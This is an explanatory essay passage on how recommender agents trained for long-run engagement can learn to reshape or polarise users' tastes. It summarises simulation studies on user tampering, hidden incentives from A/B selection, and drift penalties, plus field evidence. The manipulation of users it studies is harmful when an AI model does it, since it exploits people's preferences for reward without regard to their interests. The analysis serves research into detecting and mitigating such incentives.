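The two-self model treats users' tastes as fixed, but a recommender can change them. An agent that maximises long-run reward may have an incentive to do so, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. For instance, some have more content available, and people with strong preferences engage more than people with mild ones.

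Imagine two types of listener. One has varied tastes and plays 50% of what the app recommends. The other wants only dance hits and plays 80%. Suppose that ten days of nothing but dance hits turn the first type into the second, though she plays only 30% of the recommendations during those ten days. With one recommendation a day, the expected number of plays is:

| Policy | First 10 days | Next 50 days | Total |
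|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her present taste | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Narrow her taste, then serve it | 3 | 40 | 43 |

An RL agent that maximises the 60-day total will narrow her taste. It can do so without any concept of taste, just by learning that playing dance hits early leads to more plays later. The change isn't necessarily bad, since people often acquire new tastes from recommendations and are glad of them. But the total is 43 whether or not she is glad, so the agent has no incentive to distinguish the two cases.

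An agent rewarded for the average play rate among active users can also gain by changing who uses the service. With equal numbers of both types, the average is 65%. If the varied listeners leave, it rises to 80%, although total plays fall. A reward based on total use or retention would fall when they left.

### Simulated users, real learning algorithms

Three research groups have studied these incentives in simulations, where they could observe tastes directly and program how simulated users change. Their results show what a learning algorithm does if recommendations change people in a particular way, but not whether real people change that way.

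In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated an agent that recommends 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. They assumed that seeing a post from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on posts from her own side. They based this assumption on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

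With left-wing users, the agent spent most of the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then recommended mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked, and switched to left-wing posts for the second half. It followed the same pattern with right-wing users, but with the political sides reversed. It mostly gave centrists what they already liked, because the simulation offered no useful way to change them.

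The arithmetic resembles the dance example. The most left-wing user in training began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. Polarisation could raise her chance of clicking a left-wing post to at most 75%. If her tastes stayed the same, thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average. If seeing eight right-wing posts (eight is an invented number) were enough to raise that chance to 75%, those eight followed by 22 left-wing posts would bring 8 × 0.10 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3.

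A much simpler policy, which recommended ten posts at random and then kept recommending the source with the best record, received about as much reward. The agent therefore didn't need to polarise users deliberately to get a high reward, although the random posts would also have polarised some users by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the agent kept learning the polarising policy even though alternatives had similar rewards.

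*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared an RL recommender with a short-sighted one that considered only the next choice. It measured the value of the items users chose in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Value of the chosen items | Short-sighted | RL | RL with a penalty |
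|---|---|---|---|
| By tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first row shows ordinary engagement, which was highest under RL. But the items users chose under RL had about zero value when judged by users' initial tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far.

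The last column shows RL with a reward that weights all three measures equally. It kept users much closer to their original tastes but lost about 30% of the engagement. Carroll and colleagues chose the simulation so that RL could benefit from changing users' tastes, which may not be possible to the same extent on real services. A penalty for drift can also discourage changes that people would welcome. The random-recommendation benchmark is meant to allow for natural changes, but a person who gets random recommendations isn't really developing freely.

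### Can a short-sighted system avoid the problem?

A bandit with a daily reward has much less incentive to change users' tastes. In the dance example, it compares a 50% chance of a play today with a 30% chance and serves the listener's present taste, because its reward doesn't count the plays that would follow a change. It may still change her taste by accident, as the short-sighted recommender did in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues.

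The way developers train such a system can bring the incentive back. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrate this with a simple game in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. At each step, an agent can cooperate with its future self, which lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. An agent that counts only the present reward should never cooperate, and agents with ordinary short-sighted training almost never did.

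The researchers then trained many such agents in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Cooperation often took over, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each agent still learned only from its present reward, but those that happened to cooperate benefited from their earlier choices, so they scored better and were copied.

They also simulated a news service in which showing people a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The recommender's only objective was to predict clicks. Adding the same selection process made its predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and shifted the mix of users faster. Some change happened even without selection, because the researchers had built it into the simulation.

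Retraining alone doesn't give a bandit an incentive to change users' tastes. If a platform retrains it every week on new data, the bandit adapts to changes in those tastes and may reinforce the trend, but it still isn't rewarded for having caused it. The incentive arises when someone repeatedly keeps the versions with the best later results, as platforms do whenever they run A/B tests and launch the winners.

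Suppose a team tests two bandits, one that recommends varied music and one that happens to recommend only dance hits. After 14 days, the varied version leads with 7 plays per listener to 6.2. After 60 days, the dance version leads by 43 to 30, so a team that runs the longer test launches it, though nobody intended to narrow people's tastes. Long tests reveal delayed harm to retention, but they also favour versions that benefit from delayed changes in users.

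An agent can also learn to favor actions whose benefits come later without any selection. Krueger and colleagues tested a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0, so that future rewards counted for nothing. It still kept cooperating in three of five runs. Because the agent usually repeated its last choice, most of its data on cooperation came from steps that followed cooperation, so it credited its current choice with a benefit that the previous one had produced. A music bandit that plays dance hits every day could make the same mistake unless its description of the listener captures how her taste has changed.

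Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's earlier choices benefited a different agent. This worked well in the small tests but failed in the simulated news service.

A long-term reward for a single choice falls between the two extremes. Spotify achieved its gains in lasting listening with a reward that counts return visits over 60 days. This rewards the system for creating a habit, and a new habit is a change in the listener. Many people would be happy to have found a podcast they play every week, but the reward doesn't measure whether a particular listener is happy about it.

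### Evidence from real users

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable preference change recommenders cause in practice. Some field evidence on political attitudes has appeared since, in a 2023 study by Guess and others that Milli and colleagues cite. Guess and others experimented with the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram during an election campaign and found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents between two weeks and three months later.

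This is a good reason to doubt that the short-term reactions in the Twitter study add up to lasting hostility. Participants gave their opinions immediately after reading each tweet, and such feelings can fade within minutes. The Facebook and Instagram experiments are also limited evidence about long-horizon agents, because they compared feeds in use at the time and didn't test an RL agent acting on each person for months. They also couldn't measure any effect the algorithms have on what everyone else posts. Taste in music or podcasts may be easier to change than feelings about a political party.

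In Spotify's 2019 podcast experiment, personalised recommendations made people's listening less varied. Their tastes may have changed, or they may simply have played what was at the top of the screen. A platform could tell which by giving both groups the same recommendations after such a test and checking whether the groups still chose differently. It could then ask the people whose choices had changed whether they were glad of the change.
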